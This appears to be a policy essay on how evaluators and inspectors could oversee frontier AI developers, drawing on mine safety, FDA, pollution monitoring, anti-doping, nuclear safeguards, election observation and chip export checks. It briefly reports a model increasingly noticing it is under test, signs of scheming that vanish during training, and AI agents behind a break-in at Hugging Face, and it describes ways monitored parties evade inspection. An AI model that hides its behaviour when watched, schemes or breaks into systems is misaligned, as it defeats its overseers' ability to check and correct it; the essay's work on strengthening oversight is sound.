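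Evaluators can save time by being selective. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that evaluations with too few resources "may not amount to much". It proposes that developers make specific safety claims and that evaluators try to verify or disprove them. A small team can then spend its time on the claims that matter most. But this approach has the same weakness as the old nuclear inspections in Iraq, where inspectors correctly checked what the government had declared but missed its undeclared work. Evaluators should therefore keep some of their time, perhaps a fifth, for questions that the developer didn't raise.

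Anthropic aims to produce a proposal by 15 December on how governments could support embedded evaluators, including how to fund them, according to EconoTimes. The proposal should budget for computing as well as salaries, and for training evaluators who don't already work for METR or a lab.

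## Timing visits and limiting advance notice

An inspectorate with enough staff still has to decide when to visit and how much warning to give. A host that knows the date can clean up first, so inspectors learn little about how it operates on an ordinary day.

### Upper Big Branch

On 5 April 2010 an explosion killed 29 miners at the Upper Big Branch coal mine in West Virginia, which was run by a subsidiary of Massey Energy. Federal inspectors had visited the mine unannounced, since the Mine Act of 1977 prohibits advance notice, as Schmidt explains in *MSHA reminds mines about illegal notifications*. But after reaching the gate of a deep mine, an inspector still has to travel underground to where the crews are cutting coal.

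Investigators from the Mine Safety and Health Administration (MSHA) found that Massey used the delay to warn its crews. Whenever inspectors arrived, guards at the gate radioed the mine office, and the office telephoned underground. In a later review of its own work, MSHA (2012) concluded that the warnings let foremen correct violations before the inspectors reached them. A crew can hang a missing ventilation curtain or spread crushed limestone over explosive coal dust in minutes, and can stop doing so once the inspector has left. According to EHS Today, the mine also kept two sets of books and left hazards out of the official set.

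Prosecutors charged the mine's superintendent, Gary May, with conspiracy, partly for giving advance notice, and he went to prison. Other mines kept giving advance notice. ISHN's *Illegal and advance notice of mine inspections still going on, and on* (2012) describes several cases that MSHA made public while May's case was still in court. MSHA had more success when it did not rely on the ban. In September 2010 its inspectors arrived at another Massey mine during the evening shift and took over the telephones before anyone could call underground. They found miners cutting coal without adequate ventilation.

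The warnings at Upper Big Branch gave the crews very little time, but it was enough. The length of the notice matters only relative to the time the host needs to hide the violation. The IAEA applies this idea in its Additional Protocol, an agreement that gives inspectors wider access. The protocol normally gives a state 24 hours' notice, but as little as two hours for a building on a site where inspectors are already working.

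### Twelve weeks' notice for foreign factories

The FDA used to give foreign factories far more notice than that. Cooley's *FDA Expands Unannounced Inspections at Foreign Manufacturing Facilities* (2025) puts it at up to 12 weeks, while most American factories got none. Hogan Lovells' *FDA announces expanded use of unannounced inspections at foreign manufacturing facilities* points out that no law required the difference. It arose largely because inspectors need visas, flights and often an interpreter, and without notice they could arrive to find the factory closed for a holiday.

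On 6 May 2025 the FDA announced that it would make more unannounced visits to foreign plants producing food, medicines and other medical products. A company that books an inspector's taxi knows when the inspector will arrive, and the FDA also promised clearer rules on when its investigators should refuse hotels and cars arranged by the companies they inspect.

According to the same announcement, foreign factories had serious deficiencies more than twice as often as American ones, despite being warned. This may mean that foreign factories are much worse, or that the FDA uses its limited number of foreign visits on the most suspicious ones. It also shows that 12 weeks isn't enough to hide everything. A manager can rewrite a batch record in an afternoon, but would need months to replace a contaminated water system.

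The FDA has run two trials in India that should have shown how much advance notice affects inspection results. In the first, begun in 2014, it gave factories little or no warning. The journalist Katherine Eban reported that the share of inspections ending in the agency's most serious finding rose by almost 60%. The FDA ended the trial in 2015 without explaining why. It began another in India in 2022 and added China in 2023. NSF's *US FDA* (2025) reports that by May 2024, 94 of the 114 visits in India and 16 of the 28 in China had been unannounced. These figures only count visits. If the FDA had chosen at random which factories to warn and published both sets of results, it would know how many violations the old practice had hidden.

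### Air pollution on monitored days

The clearest measurement of the effect of a known schedule comes from American air quality monitoring. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) limits fine particles in the air and penalises counties that exceed the limit. To save money, it lets many monitoring sites sample only every sixth day, and it publishes the calendar a year ahead.

Zou (2021), in *Unwatched Pollution*, checked the days in between using a NASA satellite that passes over every day. Between 2001 and 2013, the air around these sites held 1.6% less particulate pollution on monitored days, a gap about as large as the usual one between weekdays and weekends. Other explanations are hard to find because nothing else in American life runs on a six-day cycle. The gap did not appear around sites that took samples every day, and it disappeared where a site closed.

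The gap was well above average, at over 7%, when a county's recent readings had come close to the limit, and there was almost none when its air had been good. Cities probably contributed to the gap along with factories. On days when the monitors were running, cities were 10% more likely to issue a public warning asking residents and businesses to pollute less.

A company could probably produce a larger gap than the counties' 1.6%, because it controls nearly everything inside its own building, while a county cannot switch off its traffic or its neighbours' smoke. Daily sampling would have removed the incentive to cheat, but it would have cost about $41,000 per site a year instead of $21,000. By sampling less often, the EPA saved about $12 million a year across roughly 600 sites. A random calendar, kept secret until the day, would have cost less than daily sampling, but the agency judged it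 too much trouble to run.

### How many visits are enough

A host that cares only about money will obey a rule if it expects cheating to cost more than it brings in. If p is the probability of detection, F the penalty and G the gain from cheating, the inspectorate needs p × F to be greater than G. A penalty 20 times the gain deters cheating if the host expects to be caught more than 5% of the time.

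Suppose that a violation lasts 10 days in a year and inspectors make one-day visits on random dates. With 12 visits, the chance that at least one falls on a day of the violation is about 29%. If inspectors who are there on the right day notice the violation only half the time, the chance of detection falls to about 15%.

| One-day visits a year | Chance that a visit overlaps the violation | Chance of detection if inspectors notice it half the time |
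|---|---|---|
| 4 | 11% | 5% |
| 12 | 29% | 15% |
| 24 | 50% | 29% |
| 52 | 79% | 52% |

Twelve thorough visits are worth as much as 24 careless ones. An inspectorate that doubles its visits by exhausting its inspectors may therefore gain nothing. The table also shows why penalties have to be large. At a 15% chance of detection, the AI Act's maximum fine of 3% of yearly turnover is an expected loss of 0.45%, or less than two days' sales. Bad publicity would add to that loss, but getting a better model out a month before a rival would offset at least part of it.

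All these figures assume that the host can't predict the visits. If the host gets more notice than it needs to hide a violation, the chance of detection drops to near zero however many visits there are, and no realistic fine makes up for that. Regularly spaced visits are risky for the same reason. Twelve visits a month apart are slightly more likely than randomly timed ones to catch a violation that lasts 10 days in a row (about 33%), but after two or three visits the host can predict the rest. Inspectorates should announce the number of visits, since that is what deters violations, and choose the dates with a random number generator.

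### Testing athletes without notice

Anti-doping agencies have gone further than almost anyone else to make visits unpredictable. According to antidoping.hk's *Whereabouts Submission*, athletes in a registered testing pool must tell the authorities every quarter where to find them. They give an address for each night, their training schedule, and a 60-minute slot each day between 5 a.m. and 11 p.m. when they will be at a stated place. The International Testing Agency (ITA) reminds athletes that officers may also come outside the slot. An athlete who has three missed tests or filing failures within 12 months can be banned for up to two years.

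Even a phone call can count as notice. In December 2019 a doping control officer waited for the American sprinter Christian Coleman, the 100 metres world champion, throughout his scheduled testing hour. Coleman was out shopping nearby. The officer had been told not to call, because a call would have warned Coleman. It was his third failure in a year, and the resulting ban kept him out of the Tokyo Olympics. The Court of Arbitration for Sport upheld the violation but shortened the ban from two years to 18 months, partly because other officers usually did call.

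A careful cheat can exploit gaps in the system. An athlete who fears a positive result can ignore the doorbell twice in a year without a ban, unless someone proves deliberate evasion. The Athletics Integrity Unit, which polices track and field, lets athletes change the slot right up to its start. Officers seldom come in the middle of the night, and a small dose of EPO, a hormone that makes the body produce more red blood cells, may be detectable for as little as 12 to 18 hours. If an athlete injects it late in the evening, much of that time has passed by breakfast.

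Anti-doping laboratories find very few cheats. Athletics Africa's *WADA publishes 2023 Testing Figures Report* records that 0.80% of 288,865 samples contained a banned substance or signs of a banned method. India's rate in 2024 was the highest of any major country but only 3.6%, according to Deccan Herald's *Doping woes* (2025).

The number of athletes who dope is almost certainly higher, but how much higher is disputed. *Doping in Two Elite Athletics Competitions Assessed by Randomized-Response Surveys* (Ulrich, Pope and colleagues, 2018) reports a survey of 2,167 athletes at the 2011 World Championships in Athletics in South Korea and the 2011 Pan-Arab Games in Qatar. Each athlete thought of someone whose birthday they knew. If the birthday fell in the first ten days of a month, the athlete answered a harmless question about whether that person was born in the first half of the year. Otherwise,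 the athlete answered whether they had knowingly doped in the past 12 months. Nobody else could tell which question a "yes" referred to.

The researchers could still estimate how many athletes had doped. About a third of birthdays fall in the first ten days of a month, and half of those people were born between January and June. If nobody had doped, roughly 16% of the answers would have been "yes", so anything above that has to come from the doping question. The researchers estimated that 43.6% of athletes at the World Championships and 57.1% at the Pan-Arab Games had doped. Only 0.5% and 3.6% of drug tests at the same events were positive, according to the University of Tübingen.

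*Hidden figures* (Petróczi, Cruyff and colleagues, 2022) argues that the survey's estimates are too high. Petróczi had helped with the original study and ran a second survey at both events. In it, athletes read five statements, four about birthdays and one about doping, and reported only how many were true. This method gave doping estimates of 21.2% at the World Championships and 10.6% at the Pan-Arab Games. The paper also notes that most other surveys of this type put doping among elite athletes between 0 and 25%, and that many athletes don't follow the instructions.

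Ulrich, Cléret and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing the Prevalence of Doping Among Elite Athletes*, replied that athletes had to keep the count in their heads and could easily lose track. The counting method also implied that only 8.6% of athletes at the Pan-Arab Games took vitamins or other supplements, when other research suggests about 70%, which is a serious problem for the lower estimates. Ulrich and colleagues allow for some dishonest or careless answers to their own survey and say that at least 30% and 45% had doped, but they make no claim about doping today.

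The dispute matters less for inspection than for sport, because even the lower estimate for the World Championships is about 40 times the share of positive tests there. The two numbers aren't quite comparable, since a test covers what is in the body that day and the survey covered a year, but that difference is largely a matter of timing. Athletes know the date of a championship years ahead, so a test there mostly catches people who have miscalculated. Some of the gap must also come from substances that laboratories can't detect, but nobody knows how much.

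It is also hard to tell how much the whereabouts system helps. *Doping Prevalence among U.S. Elite Athletes Subject to Drug Testing* found that doping was no more common in sports that the American agency rates as high risk, where athletes face the most tests and must provide a daily slot for testing. Heavier testing may have reduced doping in those sports, as the study suggests, or the agency's ratings may be wrong.

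### When to inspect an AI lab

Charnock and colleagues discuss four ways to time a visit to an AI developer, and continuous presence as an alternative to separate visits.

| Timing | Who decides when | Main weakness at an AI lab | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ad hoc | The developer, with the evaluator's agreement | Long gaps, and the developer can wait for a good moment | METR at Anthropic, March 2026 |
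| Periodic | A fixed calendar | The developer can prepare documents and staff | The yearly audit under Illinois' SB 315 |
| Event-triggered | An agreed trigger, such as an incident or a more capable model | The developer is often the only one who knows that the event has happened | The closest is the visit to OpenAI after the Hugging Face break-in |
| Unannounced | The evaluator | Hard to host | None announced |
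| Continuous | Nobody needs to | Cost, and familiarity with the staff | METR at Anthropic, from October 2026 |

AI labs change too fast for a yearly visit to cover much. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari point out in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* that the chemical weapons inspectorate still works largely by procedures from 1997, while AI capabilities change substantially every 6 to 24 months. Some of what an inspector would want to see lasts only for part of a training run. Charnock and colleagues cite a training run in which OpenAI's o3 model went from mentioning that it might be under test in 2% of cases to doing so in more than 20%. Signs of scheming, in which a model secretly pursues its own goal, can also grow during training and then disappear while the tendency remains.

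The Hugging Face break-in lasted about two and a half days. Twelve random one-day visits would have had only about a 10% chance of an inspector being there while it happened. But METR and Redwood Research could reconstruct much of it weeks later, because the agents had left records. Coal mines have no similar record of past dust levels. Arriving on the right day matters much less at an AI lab, provided the developer keeps its logs and saved copies of the model from different stages of training, and nobody has altered them.

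Event-triggered visits put inspectors in the right place, but only after somebody notices the event. Even if a rule had required OpenAI to call the evaluators at once, the company could not have done so during the week or more it took to trace the break-in to its own models. Triggers that don't depend on the developer would help. Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose that unusual computing patterns should automatically trigger an inspection, so that no government has to accuse another, as it must to get a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention. False alarms would be common at first, so the response to an alarm should probably begin with a request for an explanation.

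### Are unannounced visits too hard to host?

Charnock and colleagues expect developers to resist unannounced visits. Visitors need security vetting, company laptops, supervision and access to the right systems, and staff have to stop other work to answer questions. A company might need to pause or modify a large training run.

Most of this preparation can be done before the visit. A developer could vet a pool of evaluators and set up their equipment at the start of the year, then let them choose the days. Interrupting a training run is a more serious concern, since it could waste a great deal of expensive computing. But reading a run's logs or copying its latest saved version shouldn't require stopping it, so the agreement could rule out anything that does.

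A short notice period would solve some of the remaining problems. The FDA announces some domestic inspections so that the right records and people are there, but it doesn't let companies negotiate the date. An AI developer could get a few hours to find the engineers the evaluators need, on condition that it preserves all relevant records, including logs, as soon as the notice arrives.

Evaluators also don't need surprise for much of what they want to check. Charnock and colleagues note that it adds little when the developer couldn't easily change what is being checked. METR found flaws in Anthropic's monitoring that the company didn't know about, so a week's warning would hardly have helped Anthropic hide them. But a week is plenty of time to coach staff, tidy up incident reports, or pause an undisclosed training run and restart it later from a saved copy. Evaluators should save unannounced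 visits for checking things that a developer could easily change or hide if warned.

### Permanent access and the logs

Evaluators who already work in the building can surprise the company with almost no extra effort. They have badges and laptops, so each morning they can pick a random team, model or week of logs to inspect. This only works if they don't need permission for each step. METR's employee-like access at Anthropic may allow this, but OpenAI must approve each of Transluce's tests beforehand, so it will know about them in advance even though Transluce's staff are on site.

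Arms control has long used inspectors who stay on site continuously. Andersson Sundén and colleagues recount that about thirty American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk for thirteen years, while Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. The Americans watched every truck that left to make sure none carried a banned missile. They didn't need to know what happened on every production line, because a finished missile had to come out through the gate. At an AI lab, inspectors could similarly watch the system that assigns computing jobs to chips, since every large training run has to pass through it.

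Andersson Sundén and colleagues also looked at 99 inspection and monitoring arrangements in treaties from 1959 to 2015. Permanent bodies such as the IAEA used remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as states that inspected each other. The researchers recommend the same balance for an AI treaty, with continuous monitoring of things like electricity and chips, and visits when something looks wrong. *Who Watches?*, by Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues at the same Uppsala University research event, found that permanent bodies run 9 of the 13 arrangements for challenge inspections, but only 21% of all the arrangements.

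This is useful evidence about what states have been willing to sign, but it doesn't show what catches cheats. The data count treaty clauses, whether or not anyone used them, and bodies with nearly 200 member states may rely on cameras because they can't afford more inspectors. The recommendation is still sensible, and Zou's results support it independently, since sites that measured pollution every day showed no sign of gaming.

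But it matters who runs the monitor. Local governments operate many of America's pollution monitors. *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring* (Mu, Rubin and Zou, 2021) tested whether these monitors tended to shut down when the authorities expected bad air. It examined more than 1,300 monitors and found 14 metropolitan areas with clusters that showed this pattern. Most areas passed the test, but in those that failed, constant monitoring had only changed the method of cheating, from polluting on unmonitored days to shutting off monitors when bad air was expected.

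An AI developer also runs its own logs, so permanent access to them replaces surprise visits only if the developer can't quietly switch them off. A rule modeled on the whereabouts system for athletes could count each unexplained gap in the logs as a missed test, and a third within a year as a violation in itself. This would leave a company some room for accidental outages. Evaluators could also receive the logs as the systems produce them, so that they can see a gap the same day.

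Some unannounced visits would still be worthwhile, perhaps one a month, to compare the logs with the machines. An evaluator could choose a rack of chips in a data centre and check that its workload matches the log entry for that hour. Neither the logs nor these visits would reveal a training run on computers the developer had not told the evaluators about.

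## Finding sites and activities the host has not declared

Inspectors usually work from a list the host gives them. Nuclear inspectors call such a declaration correct if everything on it is accurate, and complete if it leaves nothing out. Correctness is fairly routine to check, since inspectors know where to go and what they should find there. Completeness is much harder to check, and the IAEA did little to check it until 1991.

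### Iraq's secret nuclear programme

Iraq joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1969 and later agreed to declare all its nuclear material. In June 1981 Israel bombed Osiraq, a French-built reactor at Tuwaitha that had not yet started up. According to NTI's *Iraq Nuclear Overview*, scientists from Iraq's nuclear programme reported that the attack changed the country's plans. Iraq had hoped to get plutonium from reactors it had acquired openly, but after the attack it worked in secret on enriching uranium, which means raising the share of uranium-235, the form that bombs need.

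IAEA inspectors kept visiting Tuwaitha twice a year to check two research reactors, a small fuel laboratory and a storage building. According to *IAEA nuclear inspections in Iraq* (Thorne, 1992), these made up not much more than a quarter of the site. Elsewhere on the site, Iraqi scientists were working on enrichment and on the weapon itself. Iraq also secretly produced about six grams of plutonium, partly by irradiating undeclared uranium in one of the reactors the inspectors visited.

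Most of the enrichment equipment was at Tarmiya, north of Baghdad. The equipment used large magnets to bend beams of charged uranium atoms, which separates them because the lighter atoms curve more tightly. Iraq's cover story was that Tarmiya made electrical transformers. Iraq planned a duplicate plant on a remote plateau. It had also built up nearly 400 tonnes of unreported natural uranium, some imported and some extracted at a fertiliser plant at Al Qaim. Kelley (2023), a former deputy leader of the inspections in Iraq, writes in *Verifying Nuclear Disarmament* that the United States knew what Al Qaim produced but the IAEA did not.

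After invading Kuwait in August 1990, Iraq began a crash programme to build a single bomb from the highly enriched fuel it had declared. When inspectors came that November, they found the fuel still in place and everything in order. American bombing ended the programme two months later. By then Iraq had made major progress on a weapon but still faced significant hurdles, according to a document published by the Acronym Institute.

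The inspectors had done what the agency asked of them. Kelley explains that looking for undeclared material was not part of the IAEA's normal work at the time. The agency could in theory demand a special inspection of an undeclared site, but it had almost never done so and had no hard information to justify one. Newspapers had speculated for years about secret work in Iraq, but the governments that knew more did not tell the IAEA enough to act on.

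In April 1991, even after losing the war, Iraq declared only the nuclear material it had declared before and left out Tarmiya, according to an IAEA text reproduced by FAS. The first inspectors to reach Tarmiya, in May, found wrecked buildings without equipment. But they noticed a huge electricity supply and rows of identical distribution cabinets, far more than a transformer factory would need. Veterans of America's wartime bomb programme recognised the magnet process from the inspectors' photographs, with help from new intelligence that included a defector's account.

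The team had gone to Iraq looking for centrifuges. The United States had abandoned the use of magnets to enrich uranium after the 1940s, and many people considered the method obsolete. Iraq could accept an inefficient process as long as nobody expected it. Inspectors searching for undeclared work therefore can't assume that a host will use the best method available.

### The Additional Protocol

The IAEA responded with the Additional Protocol of 1997, which expanded what states must declare and where inspectors may go. A state that accepts it must describe every building on each nuclear site, its uranium mines, its factories for enrichment equipment and its relevant research, even research that uses no nuclear material. The state must also report exports of specialised equipment, so the agency can compare one country's sales with another's purchases.

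Inspectors may go anywhere on a declared nuclear site. If they have questions about a place the state has not declared, they can ask to visit it and take swabs, which can reveal tiny traces of uranium or plutonium. The agency also studies satellite images, scientific papers and trade records for signs of undeclared activities.

These rules would have opened the other three quarters of the Tuwaitha site to inspectors. Tarmiya would have been harder, because Iraq could still have left it off the list. The agency would have needed a reason to ask about it, perhaps from trade records or information shared by a government.

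The protocol is also voluntary. More than 140 states have brought it into force, but a state with something to hide can stay out or stop applying it. Syria had not accepted it in 2007, when Israel bombed a building there that the IAEA later judged was very likely a nuclear reactor. Iran applied it from 2016 but stopped in February 2021.

Checking that a host has declared everything is slow even when the host helps. South Africa dismantled its nuclear weapons and invited the IAEA in 1993 to see what remained. The agency understood most of the programme within six months, but it did not formally conclude until 2010 that all the country's nuclear material was in peaceful use or otherwise accounted for.

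### A peanut plant without a licence

A company can keep a site off an inspector's list without a government's resources. In 2005 the Peanut Corporation of America, whose Georgia factory caused the salmonella outbreak of 2008 and 2009, opened a plant in Plainview, Texas, without the required state health licence. Texas planned its inspections from its list of licensed plants, so no health inspector visited for nearly four years.

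State officials learned of the plant only because of the outbreak. When they went inside in February 2009, they found dead rodents, droppings and bird feathers in a crawl space above the production area. The ventilation system was drawing debris from there towards the food. The state's agriculture department had certified the plant to handle organic food even though the plant had no health licence.

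Texas could have found the plant without sending anyone to search. The company's customers, suppliers, employees and organic certificate all left records that the company did not control. Comparing the list of organic producers with the list of health licences would have been enough. The Additional Protocol's trade reports allow the same kind of comparison, which is usually the cheapest way to find an undeclared site.

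### Armenia's observed polling stations

Inspecting one site can also affect what happens at sites the inspectors don't visit. The host may stop cheating, or it may cheat somewhere else. Elections are a good place to study this because observers visit only some polling stations, and many countries publish the results for each station.

*The Observer Effect in International Politics* (Hyde, 2011) studied Armenia's 2003 presidential election. Observers and journalists had reported ballot stuffing, intimidation and vote buying, mostly on behalf of the incumbent, Robert Kocharian. The OSCE's election office gave each team of observers a list of polling stations to visit. Its staff spread the teams around the country but knew almost nothing about the stations except where they were, so Hyde treated the choice of stations as nearly random. This made the election a natural experiment, meaning one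 that no researcher had set up.

In the first round, Kocharian averaged about 54% of the vote at stations without observers and 48% at stations with them. He fell just short of the 50% he needed to avoid a run-off, so the observers may have forced one. In the second round the gap was about 2 points. Stations that observers had visited only in the first round still gave him about 4 points less in the second, perhaps because local officials expected the observers back. *The Effect of Election Observation*, a later study of Ukraine's 2004 election, also found that observers' effect outlasted their visit.

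The choice of stations wasn't perfectly random. Observers reached about 70% of stations in the capital but only 28% in one rural region, and Kocharian may already have been less popular in the capital. The gap stayed above 5 points when Hyde allowed for urban stations and for those near Nagorno-Karabakh, Kocharian's home region, so regional differences in his popularity are less likely to explain it.

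The *Report on the Identification of Electoral Irregularities by Statistical Methods* raises a different objection, that the gap might be an indirect effect of the observers' presence and not a sign of fraud. In Indonesia's 2004 presidential election, which most people considered clean, the incumbent did better at stations that observers had visited, possibly because officials there followed the rules more closely. In Armenia, though, people had seen the fraud, so deterrence is the more natural explanation.

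### Why a simple comparison can mislead

The Armenian results can't show whether fraud moved from observed polling stations to unobserved ones. Suppose a party plans to add 100 false votes at each of two stations. An observer arrives at one, and the party moves 60 of the false votes planned there to the other. The observed station now has 40 false votes and the unobserved one has 160. A researcher who compares the two will conclude that the observer prevented 120 false votes, but the total is still 200.

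The comparison can also understate how useful observers are. If the observer frightens the party into cutting its false votes to 40 at the observed station and 60 at the other, the difference between the stations is only 20, even though the observer has prevented 100 false votes. Choosing the stations at random doesn't solve either problem, because the observer still affects the station used for comparison.

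Ichino and Schündeln designed an experiment in Ghana to measure this (*Deterring or Displacing Electoral Irregularities?*). In 2008 the country expected to register about 800,000 new voters and registered nearly 2 million. Some were people who had lost their voter cards and mistakenly registered again. But both main parties also drove supporters to registration centres. A party that wants to add false votes on election day needs extra names on the register so that turnout doesn't look suspicious.

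The researchers worked with Ghana's main coalition of domestic observers. They grouped 39 constituencies into threes with similar past results and randomly chose one in each group to receive observers and two to receive none. Within the 13 chosen constituencies, they randomly assigned observers to about a quarter of the electoral areas, the subdivisions where people register. The observers came unannounced. The researchers then compared how much the register had grown since 2004 across all 868 areas, accounting for how many nearby areas had observers.

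The voter register grew by 3.5 percentage points less in areas with observers than in other areas of the same constituency. But an area's growth rose by about 2.7 points for each observed area within five kilometres, as one would expect if party agents telephoned each other and drove their supporters to the next centre. Growth was also 4.1 points lower across constituencies with any observers than across those with none, although this estimate is less certain.

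| Type of electoral area | Growth of the register compared with constituencies without observers |
|---|---|
| Observed, no observed area nearby | 7.6 points lower |
| Observed, one observed area nearby | 5.9 points lower |
| Not observed, no observed area nearby | 4.1 points lower |
| Not observed, one observed area nearby | 1.4 points lower |

By the same estimates, an unobserved area with two observed neighbours grew 1.3 points more than it would have in a constituency with no observers. When the researchers compared areas with and without observers but ignored the neighbours, they found no clear effect, because that comparison missed both the deterrence and the displacement.

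The observers still did more good than harm. Ichino and Schündeln estimate that the observers prevented about 4,600 registrations in the 13 constituencies. Some of these registrations may have been legitimate, for instance if officials worked more slowly under observation. But slower work can't explain why registration rose in neighboring areas.

In *Electoral Fraud or Violence*, Asunka, Brierley and colleagues (2017) studied fraud on election day in Ghana's 2012 vote. According to Hanson's *Election Observers and Fraud in Ghana*, they randomly set the share of polling stations with observers in each constituency at 30%, 50% or 80%, then chose the stations at random. If parties move their fraud to stations without observers, those stations should have more of it in constituencies where a larger share of stations has observers. The researchers looked for ballot boxes that held more papers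 than voters had cast, and for stations where more people voted than had registered.

Polling stations with observers were about 60% less likely to show fraud. Displacement was smaller overall, and Asunka and colleagues found that it depended on local politics. Parties moved fraud to unobserved stations in areas they dominated, where they had the contacts to arrange it. In competitive areas they moved violence, which takes less organisation. The finding about fraud in party strongholds is less certain than the direct effect of observers, because it depends on comparing constituencies, which were far fewer than polling stations.

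Displacement was limited in Ghana partly because moving people takes vans, fuel and time. An AI developer can move a computing job from one data centre to another remotely if the second has spare chips. Evaluators should therefore expect more displacement than election observers do. They could test for it by randomly varying how closely they watch different research teams and checking whether computing use rises in the teams they watch least.

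### What an AI developer could leave out

Undeclared work could take place in a data centre that inspectors don't know about, or as an unreported training run in one they know about. A developer could also omit from its declaration a model that it uses only internally. Such a model has no customers who would notice it.

An American company would find it hard to hide a large data centre, because builders, chip suppliers, power companies and often a cloud provider would know about it. It could more easily leave a training run or an internal model out of its declaration, perhaps by describing the run as a test. A government could hide a whole data centre by building it on a military base and ordering suppliers to keep quiet. An agreement between the United States and China would have to deal with that possibility, while evaluators at Anthropic or OpenAI can reasonably concentrate on computers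 they already know about.

### Whole-lab inspection

*An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (AI Frontiers, August 2026) argues that the United States and China could verify a slowdown now, without new technology, by placing inspectors inside each other's frontier AI developers. It calls this whole-lab inspection.

Inspectors would work beside employees in offices and data centres, question them and examine the hardware. They would have read-only access to company messages, work logs, code and records of computing use, and AI agents would help them search for violations. The essay compares this to a chief information security officer's view of a company. It claims that detecting banned training runs or research "may be largely trivial" with such access.

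A large training run at a known lab would be hard to hide. It occupies thousands of chips for weeks, so it appears in the job scheduler's records and on the electricity meter, and dozens of people may work on it. To conceal it, the company would have to falsify many records consistently and keep all those people quiet.

However, this summer's break-in at Hugging Face shows that access to records isn't enough. OpenAI's security staff had the kind of access that the essay would give inspectors, and they were still slow to trace the break-in to the company's own models. Inspectors would also have far more to read than the investigators of that one break-in, who needed AI assistants to do their reading.

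Banned research is harder to recognise than a banned training run, because it can be small and its purpose may be unclear. The essay suggests permitting training that makes models safer while restricting training that makes them much more capable. An inspector could test a model before and after training, but the same exercises might make it both safer and more capable. METR struggled to interpret its evidence about AI research at Anthropic, even though Anthropic cooperated. Inspectors from a rival power would have to make similar judgments about people trying to mislead them.

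Those people would also know what the inspectors read. Researchers can discuss a forbidden idea on a walk, then test it on a small model under an innocent project name. Hiding the work this way would slow them down, which is useful if the aim is a slowdown, but inspectors might never find out.

The essay points out that Americans and Russians counted warheads by hand at each other's bases for years. Each side had declared those bases. The treaties did not limit warheads in storage, so inspectors did not have to look for hidden ones. Inspectors enforcing a ban on a kind of AI research would have to look for hidden research.

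States may also refuse such broad access because it would expose their companies' secrets. The essay replies that rivals can already get these secrets by hiring away staff, spying and hacking. That is partly true, but those methods are risky and yield only some of the secrets, while an inspector with access to all the code could take a great deal. Governments would probably close off some rooms and files, and those would be the obvious places to hide banned work.

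Whole-lab inspection is still a good idea for known labs, and much of it could start sooner than schemes that need new hardware. "Trivial" is the wrong word for anything smaller than a major training run. The essay relies on counting chips to find undeclared labs.

### Counting chips

Chip accounting resembles the way nuclear inspectors account for uranium. A few companies design and manufacture nearly all the most advanced AI chips. They would hand over records of what they made and whom they sold it to. Inspectors would count the chips in declared data centres and compare the total with those records. A shortfall would mean that chips had broken, sat unused in a warehouse or gone somewhere undeclared. Satellite images and electricity records would help to find the missing chips.

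How well the method works depends on the size of the error. If a country has bought 5 million advanced chips and inspectors can account for 99% of them, 50,000 chips are still unaccounted for. Baker and colleagues define large-scale computing as the work of thousands of advanced chips over several months, so even a 1% error could hide several projects of that size.

Electricity use would expose some undeclared sites. At roughly 2 kilowatts per chip, including cooling, 50,000 chips in one place would draw about 100 megawatts, which is hard to conceal. Split among ten sites, they would draw about 10 megawatts at each, which could pass for the demand of an ordinary factory. Training one model across ten sites is slower and harder, but a government that wanted to hide the training might accept the delay, as Iraq accepted an inefficient way to enrich uranium.

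Records from today's suppliers also won't show who bought a used server from a bankrupt company three years ago. China is building its own chip industry, and foreigners would have to trust or inspect that industry's records. An agreement should therefore start counting chips as early as possible, before more of them change hands. Inspectors also need to visit data centres, because a sales record shows only where a chip was supposed to go.

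### American checks on exported chips

The United States already sends officials abroad to look at AI chips. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security restricts exports of advanced chips, mainly to keep them from China. Its end-use checks can take place before a sale, to see whether the buyer is genuine, or after delivery, when an officer asks to see the goods, compares their serial numbers with the export papers and asks how the buyer uses the goods.

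An officer can check a random sample of servers instead of every one. Checking 10,000 servers at one minute each would take about 21 eight-hour days, but if 5% of them were missing, a random sample of 60 serial numbers would have a 95% chance of including at least one missing server. The officer has to choose the sample, and the company must not learn the serial numbers in time to borrow the missing machines from somewhere else.

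In early 2025 the bureau had only about a dozen export control officers abroad, who also checked machine tools, aircraft parts and many other goods. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, estimated that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024. Such a wide range shows how little anyone knew about where the chips had gone.

Officers also need the host government's cooperation. In China the commerce ministry has to agree to each visit. Under a policy the bureau adopted in October 2022, if a government's stalling prevents a check within 60 days of the request, the bureau can put the company on a public list of unverified buyers, which makes further purchases harder. After another 60 days it can move to much stricter export restrictions. Delay therefore hurts the buyer, whereas Iraq usually gained from its delays.

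A more basic limit is that checking where chips are reveals little about how they are used. In 2025 the *Wall Street Journal* described Chinese engineers who flew to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives and trained AI models on rented servers there. An officer visiting that data centre could have found every chip in place. To learn what the chips were doing, the officer would have needed the operator's customer records and job logs, and someone able to interpret them.

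End-use checks are still a useful base for an AI inspectorate. They have given officials practice in finding a particular server in a foreign building, and rules for what happens when a company refuses a check. The checks would be much more informative if companies also had to show who has used the chips.

### Six layers of verification

Baker and colleagues divide the problem into checking what a party declares and finding what it doesn't. To rule out undeclared work, inspectors have to show that known data centres have no unexplained computing use, and that nobody has a large hidden data centre or a scattered collection of chips. The researchers propose six layers of checks that could each contribute to all of these tasks:

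| Layer | How it would work | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips keep a protected record of what they run | Unsolved technical problems, and older chips may need replacing |
| Network taps | Devices read the data passing between chips and compare it with declared work | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Sensors | Power meters and similar devices estimate total computing, which must match the declared total | Small jobs can hide within the margin of error |
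| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations privately | Depends on how many people know, and how loyal they are |
| Interviews | Inspectors look for inconsistencies between accounts | Depends on how well people lie |
| National intelligence | Governments use spies, hacking and intercepted messages | Other countries may not be able to verify the findings |

The last three could begin fairly soon. Baker and colleagues think a determined state could get around the technical layers until researchers make substantial progress on them.

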